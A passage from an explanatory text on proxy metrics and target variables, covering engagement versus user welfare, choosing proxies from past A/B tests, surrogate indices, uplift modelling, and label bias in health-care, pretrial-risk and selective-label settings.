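In each formula, the first part covers the items the reflective side wanted, and the second covers the extra ones the user views on impulse. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 3 and W = 1, the model gives:

| | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
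| Content that stays useful for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish content | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Even more moreish content | 0.8 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same number of items viewed, but the user benefits four times as much in the second. A platform that records only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions will lengthen until the user gets no net benefit. After that the user suddenly quits, despite being the platform's most engaged user by session length.

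Moreish content can benefit users. If moreishness also makes items more enjoyable, so that v = 3 + p, the net benefit rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 as p increases to about 0.55, and then falls. Engagement can also be a misleading measure when p is zero, if the content takes longer to satisfy the user but each item is worth less. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching longer than the one short video they needed.

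The model defines what is good for the user by what their reflective side values, a choice some people would dispute. It also assumes that users can accurately estimate how much they will benefit from a visit, and that one item doesn't affect the next. The model shows that longer sessions can coincide with lower welfare, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that the gap between proxy and target may be common, because impulsive reactions are faster, more frequent and easier to predict than considered choices. A model trained on clicks and views would therefore learn mostly from impulses. This explanation is plausible but needs testing by comparing users' clicks with what they say on reflection.

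### When a rough proxy is good enough

Most of these theorems describe what happens in the limit, as a system selects harder and harder or pursues a proxy indefinitely, so they don't show that every proxy fails. A feed that picks from 500 candidate posts may never reach the point where the outcome starts to fall.

How bad it is to maximise a proxy also depends on the alternatives. In the example with random misleading pictures, even the worst selection was no worse than choosing articles at random. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the platform did better by pursuing its incomplete proxy for a while than by doing nothing.

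Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this kind of limited pursuit is safe. Small increases in the proxy also raise the overall value if the proxy contains the goods that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and if the system gives up other goods only when this raises the proxy. In the four-good example, revenue and engagement quality meet the first condition until all four goods reach 5, at which point the platform should stop or choose a different proxy. The platform could safely go on raising the proxy if it could hold the omitted goods constant, but this is difficult when nobody has a full list of them.

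Kleinberg and colleagues also give conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising users' welfare: none of the content is very moreish, and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose p is never above 0.05, v is always within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed for the user leads to sessions of five items. By their formula, the user loses at most

2 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.05 × 3.1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.16

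from a net benefit of about 10. A library of short reference articles might come close to these conditions, but an endless feed of videos probably wouldn't.

### How hard to select, and who can respond

Designers can often limit the risk by selecting less strictly on the proxy. In the normal example with 10,000 items, picking at random from the top 1 per cent gives an average outcome of 1.6, compared with 2.3 for the single highest-scoring item. In the example with misleading pictures, picking at random from the top 300 articles gives an average quality of 0.97, compared with 0.50 for the top ten. Designers who don't know how the errors are distributed may accept the proportionally smaller loss in the first case to avoid the larger one in the second.

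Learning about the errors requires looking at the items with the highest scores, since a sample of ordinary items will contain few of the largest errors. A second proxy may also help, and Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies as a subject for future work. If the site in the picture example had another score that inflated ten articles, again picked at random, it could rank each article by the lower of its two scores. The chance that any article was inflated on both would be only about 1 per cent. But this works only if the errors are unrelated, and a sensational headline might raise both clicks and shares.

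The past data may also be a poor guide if people can change the proxy. Publishers can rewrite their headlines and a site's own staff can make its buttons larger, whereas air pressure doesn't change because forecasters rely on it. Designers can ask what each group's easiest way to raise the proxy is. If publishers can most easily get more finished reads by writing better articles, ranking by finished reads may improve the site. But if it is easier to cut every article to two paragraphs, finished reads will soon be a worse guide to quality than they were in the past data.

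## Testing a proxy against the outcome

A site that ranks by a proxy assumes that raising the proxy will also raise the outcome. An A/B test that measures both can check this, but the outcome may take months to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. The specialists agreed that platforms care most about long-term results but can't run ordinary tests for long enough to observe them. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and large platforms run at least 10,000 a year.

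A company with many past tests can use them to judge its proxies:

1. Define the slow outcome precisely, for example the share of users who still visit six months later.
2. Collect past A/B tests that ran long enough to measure both this outcome and the candidate proxies.
3. Calculate each test's effect on the proxies and on the outcome, and compare these effects across tests.
4. Choose the proxy, or the weighted combination of proxies, whose effects best predict the effects on the outcome.
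5. After launching changes that raised the proxy, keep a random group of users on the old version for months to see whether the outcome really improved.

Many companies call the slow outcome their "north star metric".

### Differences between users and effects of changes

Checking whether users who click more also stay longer would be quicker, but the result can mislead if something else affects both. Suppose half of a news site's readers have plenty of free time. They click on 20 articles a week, and 80 per cent of them still visit six months later. The other half click on 5 articles a week, and 40 per cent still visit. Across readers, retention (the share of users who keep using the site) is 2.7 percentage points higher for each extra weekly click. Based on this pattern, we would expect retention to rise by 2.7 points if new headlines added one click a week for everyone. But headlines don't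 give anyone more free time, so retention may not change at all.

Statistical adjustments for such differences between users may not be enough. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month test of how many advertisements the internet radio service Pandora should play. Even with detailed controls, estimates from ordinary user records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

A/B tests avoid this problem because random assignment gives each version similar users. Here are four past tests from an invented news site:

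| Change tested | Effect on clicks | Later effect on retention |
|---|---|---|
| Bolder headlines | +3% | −0.2% |
| Faster pages | +1% | +0.1% |
| Filter against misleading headlines | −1% | +0.2% |
| Fewer notifications | −2% | +0.1% |

Three of the four changes moved clicks and retention in opposite directions, and the correlation between the two columns is −0.82. Assuming the effects are additive, launching every change that raised clicks would have lowered retention by 0.1 per cent in total, while launching the three changes that raised retention would have increased it by 0.4 per cent. This could happen even on a site where heavy clickers stay longer than light ones.

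Four tests are too few to settle the matter, because they would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, about 18 per cent of the time even if the two effects were unrelated. Faster pages also raised both measures, so clicks may be a reasonable proxy when testing changes to speed but a bad one when testing changes to headlines. The workshop's participants generally agreed that a proxy works well only among tests of the same kind.

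### Chance errors that affect both measures

Chance errors can make a proxy look better than it is. If one version happens to get more enthusiastic readers, its clicks and retention will both look high, even if the change being tested had no effect. Analysts can see this by reshuffling users at random between the versions, which removes any true effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that clicks and retention still appear strongly related across many such placebo tests.

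Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, found that the chance errors of many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of the long-term outcome. In their simulated example, the true effects have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.2, while the chance errors have a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7. The correlation between the measured effects is then

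(0.01 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.7) ÷ (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.53

so a weak proxy looks like a fairly good one. Analysts can estimate the errors from the variation between users within each test and subtract their contribution, which brings the figure back to about 0.2. They can also split each test's users at random into two halves, and compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other. A lucky draw in one half then has no influence on the other.

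### Different proxies for small and large tests

A proxy that truly tracks the outcome is still of little use if its own effects are too noisy to measure. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

quality = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise)

The true correlation is the one between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Noise is the variance of the proxy's chance errors divided by the variance of its true effects, and it shrinks as tests get larger. Here are two invented proxies:

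| | True correlation | Noise in a small test | Quality | Noise with 16 times as many users | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

Clicks are the better proxy in the small test and return visits in the large one. If the effects follow bell curves centred on zero, quality also gives the chance that the proxy's measured effect has the same sign as the true effect on the outcome:

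chance of agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π

This is about 60 per cent for a quality of 0.30 and 76 per cent for 0.73.

Tripuraneni and colleagues applied the method to 307 past tests of a large recommendation system. They combined three metrics that specialists had picked, with weights that depended on the size of each test. On tests not used for fitting, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method with fixed weights and 0.26 for the best single metric. One of the three metrics seemed reasonable but scored only 0.03. If the formula's assumptions hold, even the best combination would get the sign of the effect right in only about 60 per cent of tests, though many of the errors would be on effects close to zero.

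*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023), by a team from Google and Harvard, reports a similar trade-off among 70 metrics in more than 300 tests. The outcome was the number of daily active users in the last week of each 30-day test. Metrics that often showed a statistically significant effect tended to correlate less with this outcome. The team searched for weighted combinations of metrics that were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other combination could do better on either frequency of significant effects or correlation with the outcome without doing worse on the other, and chose one of them.

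They checked this proxy on more than 500 new tests over the following six months. It gave a significant result 8.5 times as often as an early reading of daily active users. Among tests with a significant final effect on daily active users, the proxy's effect was also significant in 72 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for the early reading. The proxy and the outcome never moved significantly in opposite directions, although they had done so in under 1 per cent of tests in the team's other analyses.

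This is fairly strong evidence because the team checked the result on new tests, but the "long-term" outcome was only a month away. The team also found some metrics that correlated with daily active users but were too narrow for the final proxy, and added them directly to the recommendation system's machine learning models. A company could choose its target variables this way too, but it would have to test them again after optimising for them.

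### Using the proxy and the outcome together

Some tests measure the proxy precisely and the outcome roughly. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows how to weight the two measurements, using 15 Netflix tests with 50 test versions. The proxy was clicks and the outcome was plays. About 60 per cent of the versions had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25 per cent did on plays.

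The best weights depend on the size of the test. Clicks get all the weight below about 2 million users per version, 52 per cent at the median size of about 5 million, and about 10 per cent at 25 million, with plays getting the rest. Chou calculates that Netflix would get more plays by using this blend than by using either measure alone. The calculation assumes that effects follow bell curves, but simulations with more extreme effects gave similar results.

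The simulations also show that a team looking only at the proxy can make more mistakes as its tests get larger. Suppose a change slightly raises clicks but has no effect on plays. A small test will probably miss the rise in clicks, but a large one will detect it, and the team will launch a useless change.

### The surrogate condition and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers faced the same problem earlier. In AIDS trials, doctors could measure patients' CD4 white blood cell counts well before they could compare death rates. A surrogate is an early measurement that researchers use to estimate a treatment's effect on a later outcome. According to *PROXIMA* (2026), the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions in 1989 under which an effect on the surrogate can substitute for the effect on the outcome.

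*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives the central condition as follows. Once we know a person's surrogate value and their characteristics before treatment, knowing whether they had the treatment tells us nothing more about their outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, characteristics, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate, characteristics)

On a news site, this would mean that among similar readers with the same number of clicks, those who saw the new headlines are as likely to stay as those who saw the old ones. Misleading headlines would break this condition, because a click that leads to a disappointing article does less to bring a reader back. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in clicks normally raises retention by 0.1 per cent. Bolder headlines raise clicks by 3 per cent, which should raise retention by 0.3 per cent, but disappointment lowers it by 0.5 per cent, so retention falls by 0.2 per cent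 overall, as in the table of four tests.

This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a surrogate that normally rises with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. The paradox can also occur when the surrogate matters more for some people than others. Suppose half the readers are regulars, who will stay whatever they click on, and half are newcomers, who leave if they find too little to read. A change that gives each regular three more clicks a week and each newcomer one fewer will raise the average by one click a week but drive newcomers away.

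### The surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely captures everything a change does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into a prediction of the long-term outcome. They fit the prediction to older data that include the outcome, apply it to everyone in the new experiment, and compare the average prediction for the two groups. A simple version, with invented figures, uses only visits in the first two weeks:

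| Visits in first two weeks | Past users who stayed | Users of old version | Users of new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| One or two | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Three or more | 80% | 20% | 25% |

old version: 0.40 × 20 + 0.40 × 50 + 0.20 × 80 = 44 per cent

new version: 0.30 × 20 + 0.45 × 50 + 0.25 × 80 = 48.5 per cent

The estimated effect on retention is 4.5 percentage points, months before anyone can measure it. This is correct under three assumptions:

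- assignment to the versions is random, or as good as random among people with the same known characteristics
- Prentice's condition holds for the early measurements taken together
- people with the same characteristics and early measurements have the same prospects in the older data as in the new experiment.

If the new version draws visits by sending daily alerts, a third visit indicates less interest than it used to, and the estimate will be too high. A participant in the workshop described a similar case in which a company finds that day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement and starts sending notifications every seven days.

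Athey and colleagues tested the index on a randomised job-training programme in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller. The index can be more precise because it leaves out later chance events that affect people's employment. But Sigerson and colleagues warn that the standard error doesn't account for assumptions that may be wrong, so these estimates can look more certain than they are.

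### The Netflix evaluation

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked a simple index against later results at Netflix. The index predicted an outcome's average over 63 days from its daily values in the first 14. The 200 tests, all of personalisation algorithms, compared 1,098 new versions with the existing ones.

The index and the 63-day results led to the same conclusion (significantly better, significantly worse or neither) for about 95 per cent of versions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because labelling every version "neither" would have matched the 63-day results about 79 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent also seems slightly too high. Zhang and colleagues report that 86.5 per cent of the index's results were not significant, compared with about 79 per cent of the 63-day results, so the two could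 agree on at most about 92.5 per cent of versions.

Using the index, Netflix would have launched 65 of every 100 versions that it would have launched on the 63-day results, along with about 17 others. None of the versions chosen using the index was significantly worse over 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running 53 per cent more tests would make up for the missed launches. They conclude that shorter tests would probably be worthwhile, because two-week tests could let Netflix run up to four times as many.

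The study doesn't show whether clicks are a good proxy for retention, because it predicts an outcome from early readings of the same outcome. The first 14 days also make up 22 per cent of the 63-day average, so some of the agreement comes from this overlap. Later work at Netflix combined several different metrics into a new proxy. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares rules for launching changes on 123 past tests, and reports that the company then adopted the new proxy and calculated it for 257 tests.

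### When early and late effects have opposite signs

Most people at the workshop thought it rare for a short-term effect to have the opposite sign to the long-term one. They also found it hard to improve on an early reading of the outcome itself, and distrusted elaborate indices that nobody could explain. But they named some kinds of change where reversals are more common, including changes to how a system judges the quality of content. Sigerson and colleagues cite these cases:

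- Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month they were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.
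- Facebook began to send only relevant notifications. Users spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

A new target variable also changes the kind of content people see, so a team choosing one shouldn't be too reassured by the low overall rate of reversals. That rate is uncertain, because companies tend to stop a test early if it is clearly going badly and so have few long tests of harmful changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

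Effects can also grow slowly without changing sign. Participants said that a ranking change on social media may take about a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it would reach only about 15 per cent of that size by the end of a seven-day test.

### Holdout groups

A proxy that did well in past tests can still fail through causal Goodhart once staff design changes to raise it. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, describes teams there that raised a proxy by 20 per cent and later found that the long-term metric had barely moved. Schultzberg doesn't give details of these tests but illustrates the problem with a bigger "like" button, which increases the number of liked songs without improving the music.

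Spotify often launches a change to 90 per cent of users and keeps the other 10 per cent on the old version for several weeks. Zito and colleagues recommend a cumulative holdout, a group that receives none of the changes launched because of a given proxy. Suppose a site launches ten changes, and its proxy predicts that each will raise retention by 0.1 percentage points. Retention in the holdout group should then be one point lower than among other users. If it is only 0.3 points lower, the predicted gains were too large, perhaps partly because the site launched changes whose test results were high by chance.

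Only large sites can measure such small differences. By the rough formula used earlier for clicks, a site would need about 186,000 users in each of two equal groups to distinguish 70 per cent retention from 70.3 per cent. Users in a holdout also miss any real improvements, and engineers have to maintain the old version.

### Predicting a purchase and predicting an effect

Holdouts and A/B tests measure the average effect of a change. An advertiser also has to decide which people should see an advertisement, and there the chance that someone will buy can be a poor proxy for the chance that the advertisement will make them buy. A customer who would buy anyway brings the advertiser nothing extra. In this invented example, a shop has three groups of customers:

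| Customers | Buy without the advertisement | Buy with it | Extra purchases per 1,000 people shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 30% | 30.5% | 5 |
| Occasional | 4% | 7% | 30 |
| Irritated by advertising | 10% | 8% | −20 |

A model that predicts purchases would rank the regular customers first and the irritated ones second. Uplift modelling instead predicts the difference between the two purchase rates, so it would rank the occasional customers first and the irritated ones last.

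No log contains this difference for any individual, because nobody both sees and doesn't see the same advertisement. Analysts can run an experiment, train one model on people who saw the advertisement and another on people who didn't, and subtract the second prediction from the first. They can also create a label whose average equals the effect. If a coin toss decides who sees the advertisement, they give a label of 2 to each buyer who saw it, −2 to each buyer who didn't, and 0 to everyone else. Among 1,000 occasional customers, 35 of the 500 who see it buy something, as do 20 of the 500 who don't. The average label is

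(35 × 2 − 20 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 0.03

which is the true effect of 3 percentage points. But the labels vary so much that the standard error is about 1.5 points, half the size of the effect.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which customers a company should target. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue. Targeting by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison of targeting by the index with targeting by the true outcome had too little data to detect small differences.

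### Good decisions from biased estimates

An uplift estimate can be inaccurate and still be useful. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) points out that an advertiser only needs to know whether the effect is large enough to justify the cost. Suppose an advertisement is worth showing if it raises the chance of a purchase by more than 1 percentage point, and its true effect on a certain customer is 2 points. An estimate of 5 points is off by 3 points but leads the advertiser to show the advertisement, which is the right decision, while an estimate of 0.8 points is off by only 1.2 but leads to the wrong one.

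They argue that biased data can be better than unbiased data if there is much more of it, as with the site-visit labels for purchases. Companies usually show advertisements to people they already expect to buy, so their ordinary records give biased estimates of the effect. Suppose the true effect is 2 points, and an advertisement is worth showing if its effect is above 1 point. A model trained on the ordinary records gives estimates that average 1.6 points with a standard deviation of 0.3, while one trained on a small experiment gives estimates that average 2 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the estimates are normally distributed, the biased model makes the right decision about 98 per cent of the time and the unbiased one about 75 per cent. But if the bias pulled the average below 1 point, more data would make the wrong decision more likely.

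Fernández-Loría and Provost extend the argument to models that don't estimate effects. They used records of almost 14 million people from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown an advertisement to a random 85 per cent of them. One model estimated the advertisement's effect on each person. The other predicted who would buy without seeing it. This second model trained only on people who hadn't seen the advertisement, so it had less than a sixth as much data. They tested both models on people left out of the training. Targeting the people predicted to be most likely to buy without the advertisement produced at least as many purchases as targeting those with the largest estimated effects, however many people the advertiser targeted.

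Targeting the people most likely to buy worked in this case because they also tended to be the most influenced by the advertisement, and because purchases were easier to predict than the advertisement's effects. In the invented shop, where regular customers hardly respond, the same approach would waste most of the advertising. Fernández-Loría and Provost also warn that predicting outcomes has worked badly for keeping customers from leaving, where some offers can backfire.

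They recommend testing any such model in a randomised experiment, even if it makes no causal estimates. The test usually needs much less data than training a model to estimate individual effects. The shop could show the advertisement to a random half of each model's chosen customers and count how many more purchases they make than the other half.

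## High-stakes predictions: when the label misstates need or risk

An advertiser whose model picks the wrong customers loses some sales. Hospitals, courts and lenders use the same methods to decide who gets extra medical care, who waits for trial in jail and who can borrow money. Their labels often come from records kept for other purposes, such as bills and arrest reports.

### Medical costs as a label for medical need

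Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who should join. By industry estimates, algorithms of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital.

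The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for one year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients in the top 45 per cent.

Outside researchers can rarely examine commercial algorithms, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this algorithm's inputs, label and scores, along with the patients' medical records and bills. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using data from 2013 to 2015. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or lung disease.

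At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Earlier long-term studies suggest that the difference in diabetes severity alone would mean a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

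To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the researchers simulated swaps at the cut-off. They replaced a White patient above it with a sicker Black patient from below, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The swaps behind the second figure used patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, and never replaced a White patient with a sicker White one. The figure therefore does not predict what a better algorithm would select. When the researchers trained an algorithm to predict chronic conditions, 26.7 per cent of its top-scoring patients were Black.

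### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The original algorithm worked well by the usual tests. Its scores were roughly calibrated on cost for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

However, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive and treat Black patients.

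An invented example shows how a model can predict cost perfectly and still misjudge need:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per chronic condition | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Predicted cost for a patient with 3 conditions | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| Conditions of a patient with a predicted cost of $6,000 | 3 | 4 |

If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000, a patient in group A needs three conditions to qualify and a patient in group B needs four.

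Comparing the groups' average costs would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients at the hospital had higher average costs than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2.

Cost was still a defensible label. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Health systems also assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from the extra help. As with the shop's regular customers and its advertisement, that may not be true, and finding out would require estimating the programme's effect on each kind of patient.

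### How to audit a label by group

Other teams can use the same approach:

1. Choose a second measure of the outcome that does not share the suspected flaw of the target variable.
2. Compare the groups' averages on this measure among people with equal scores, especially near the cut-off.
3. Make the same comparison for the target variable. If the groups match on the target but differ on the second measure, the label is the likely cause. If they differ on both, the model or its data may also be at fault.
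4. Train new models on other labels and change nothing else.
5. Fix the number of places, and see whom each model selects.

The auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, even if the model does not use this information.

For the last two steps, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

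| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Proportion who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group. That group's share of chronic conditions was about two-fifths higher, its share of total costs a quarter lower, and its share of avoidable costs almost the same. A health system that cares mostly about preventing emergencies would therefore lose very little by making the change.

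Doctors corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each score band would have given 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams kept the same data and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758, which is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity in the scores. The paper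 gives no results for patients whom a hospital selected with the new index, and describes the change as something for a future version of the product.

The second measure can also be flawed, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap in health was larger than 26.3 per cent. Blood test results don't depend on a diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who were tested. Using several measures with different weaknesses, as this study did, is safer than relying on one, for the reasons given under construct validity.

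Later researchers have tried to make such audits routine. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a measure called AEquity on the same three kinds of label, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased one. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has reviewers of hospital models check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. It also describes a stroke model in which sinusitis and colon cancer screening were significant predictors, although they are irrelevant to strokes and instead suggest that someone uses a lot of health care.

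An audit also requires someone to know that the algorithm exists. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an organisation that pays for health care and uses algorithms in almost every part of its business, from care management to marketing. It also quotes a professional body that wanted to know more about which clinical algorithms are in use.

### Arrests as a label for offending

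American judges often consult a risk score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. The score is meant to measure danger to the public, but its developers usually train it on later arrests or convictions, which depend on where the police are as well as on what people do. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite research from Seattle in which concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. They also cite a study that measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the chance of a ticket for the same amount of speeding varied between neighbourhoods.

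With such a label, giving a model more information can make its predictions worse. In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, of whom 200 commit one offence every year and 800 never offend. The police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a tenth in the second. Here is what happens to residents who had no arrest in year one:

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
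|---|---|---|
| Residents with no arrest in year one | 900 | 980 |
| Of these, offend in year two | 100 (11%) | 180 (18%) |
| Of these, arrested in year two | 50 (5.6%) | 18 (1.8%) |

A model given people's past arrests and neighbourhood would correctly predict that those in the first neighbourhood are three times as likely to be arrested. Yet they are less likely to offend, because heavy policing had already caught more of the offenders there. Without the neighbourhood feature, the model would predict a 3.6 per cent chance of arrest for both groups. This would still be a poor estimate of offending, but it would no longer rank the group less likely to offend as the higher risk.

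Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a feature tends to rise with the proxy but fall with the true outcome among people who are alike on the other features. Leaving that feature out then improves predictions of the true outcome, assuming it enters the model as a linear term. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, adding features generally helps.

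The researchers applied this to 25,918 felony cases from one American county. Nobody knows which of these people reoffended without being caught, so they simulated offending under different assumptions. If people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere, leaving out whether the arrest took place in such an area improved the predictions. If they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, leaving it out made the predictions worse. The choice of features therefore depends on an assumption that can't be tested with arrest records.

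The same researchers could check their answer in health care, using synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 features, and a second from 128 features that excluded past costs and demographic information. However many places were available, the second model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases and selected more Black patients. A team that has only a cost label can therefore reduce the harm by choosing its features carefully.

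The first step of the audit is much harder for courts, because they have no equivalent of a blood test for unreported crime. Surveys can estimate offending across a population but can't show whether a particular defendant has offended. Arrest data may also change if police use a model's predictions to plan their patrols.

### When only some people have a label

Even if every offence led to an arrest, a court would learn how defendants behave before trial only by releasing them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have the same gap in their records, and so do employers, who learn how well people do the job only after hiring them.

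Suppose 100 defendants look identical in a court's database. At the hearing, the judge learns that 60 have a relative who will bring them to court and 40 do not. The judge releases the 60 and detains the other 40.

| | Released | Detained |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 60 | 40 |
| Would miss a court date if released | 6 | 20 |
| Appears in the data | Yes | No |

A model trained on the released defendants would predict that 10 per cent of people like these miss a court date. If the court then released all 100, 26 would miss one. Testing the model on other released defendants would not reveal the error, because the same judges chose them in the same way.

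Without further assumptions, the data give only a range. If none of the 40 detained people would have missed a date, the true rate is 6 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 46 per cent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives similar limits, for certain loss functions, when the judge knows something the algorithm does not. An exact figure requires assuming that released and detained people with the same recorded features would behave alike, which is false in this example, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the second assumption can also be false, since some defendants may be ineligible for bail.

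That paper suggests using the experts' own agreement to fill in some of the missing labels. If nearly every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, the model could treat this as evidence that such people are high-risk. But judges can agree because they share a prejudice, and the model would then copy it. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method for filling in missing labels depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. A lender could avoid the problem by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally reject, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing people at random.

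### Comparing an algorithm with judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to get around some of the missing labels. Some judges release more people than others, and courts often assign cases to them almost at random, so their defendants should be similar on average. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases:

| | Released | Crimes by those released |
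|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 120 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 96 |
| Lenient judge, with 100 more detained by the algorithm | 800 | 80 |

The algorithm ranks the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, and the researchers remove the 100 with the highest predicted risk. They know what all 900 did, so they can count the crimes committed by the remaining 800. In this example, those 800 committed 80 crimes, compared with 96 for the strict judge at the same release rate. The method doesn't require guesses about detained people, but it can only test an algorithm that detains more people than the lenient judge. The algorithm also benefits from the lenient judge's decisions, since that judge had already detained 100 people.

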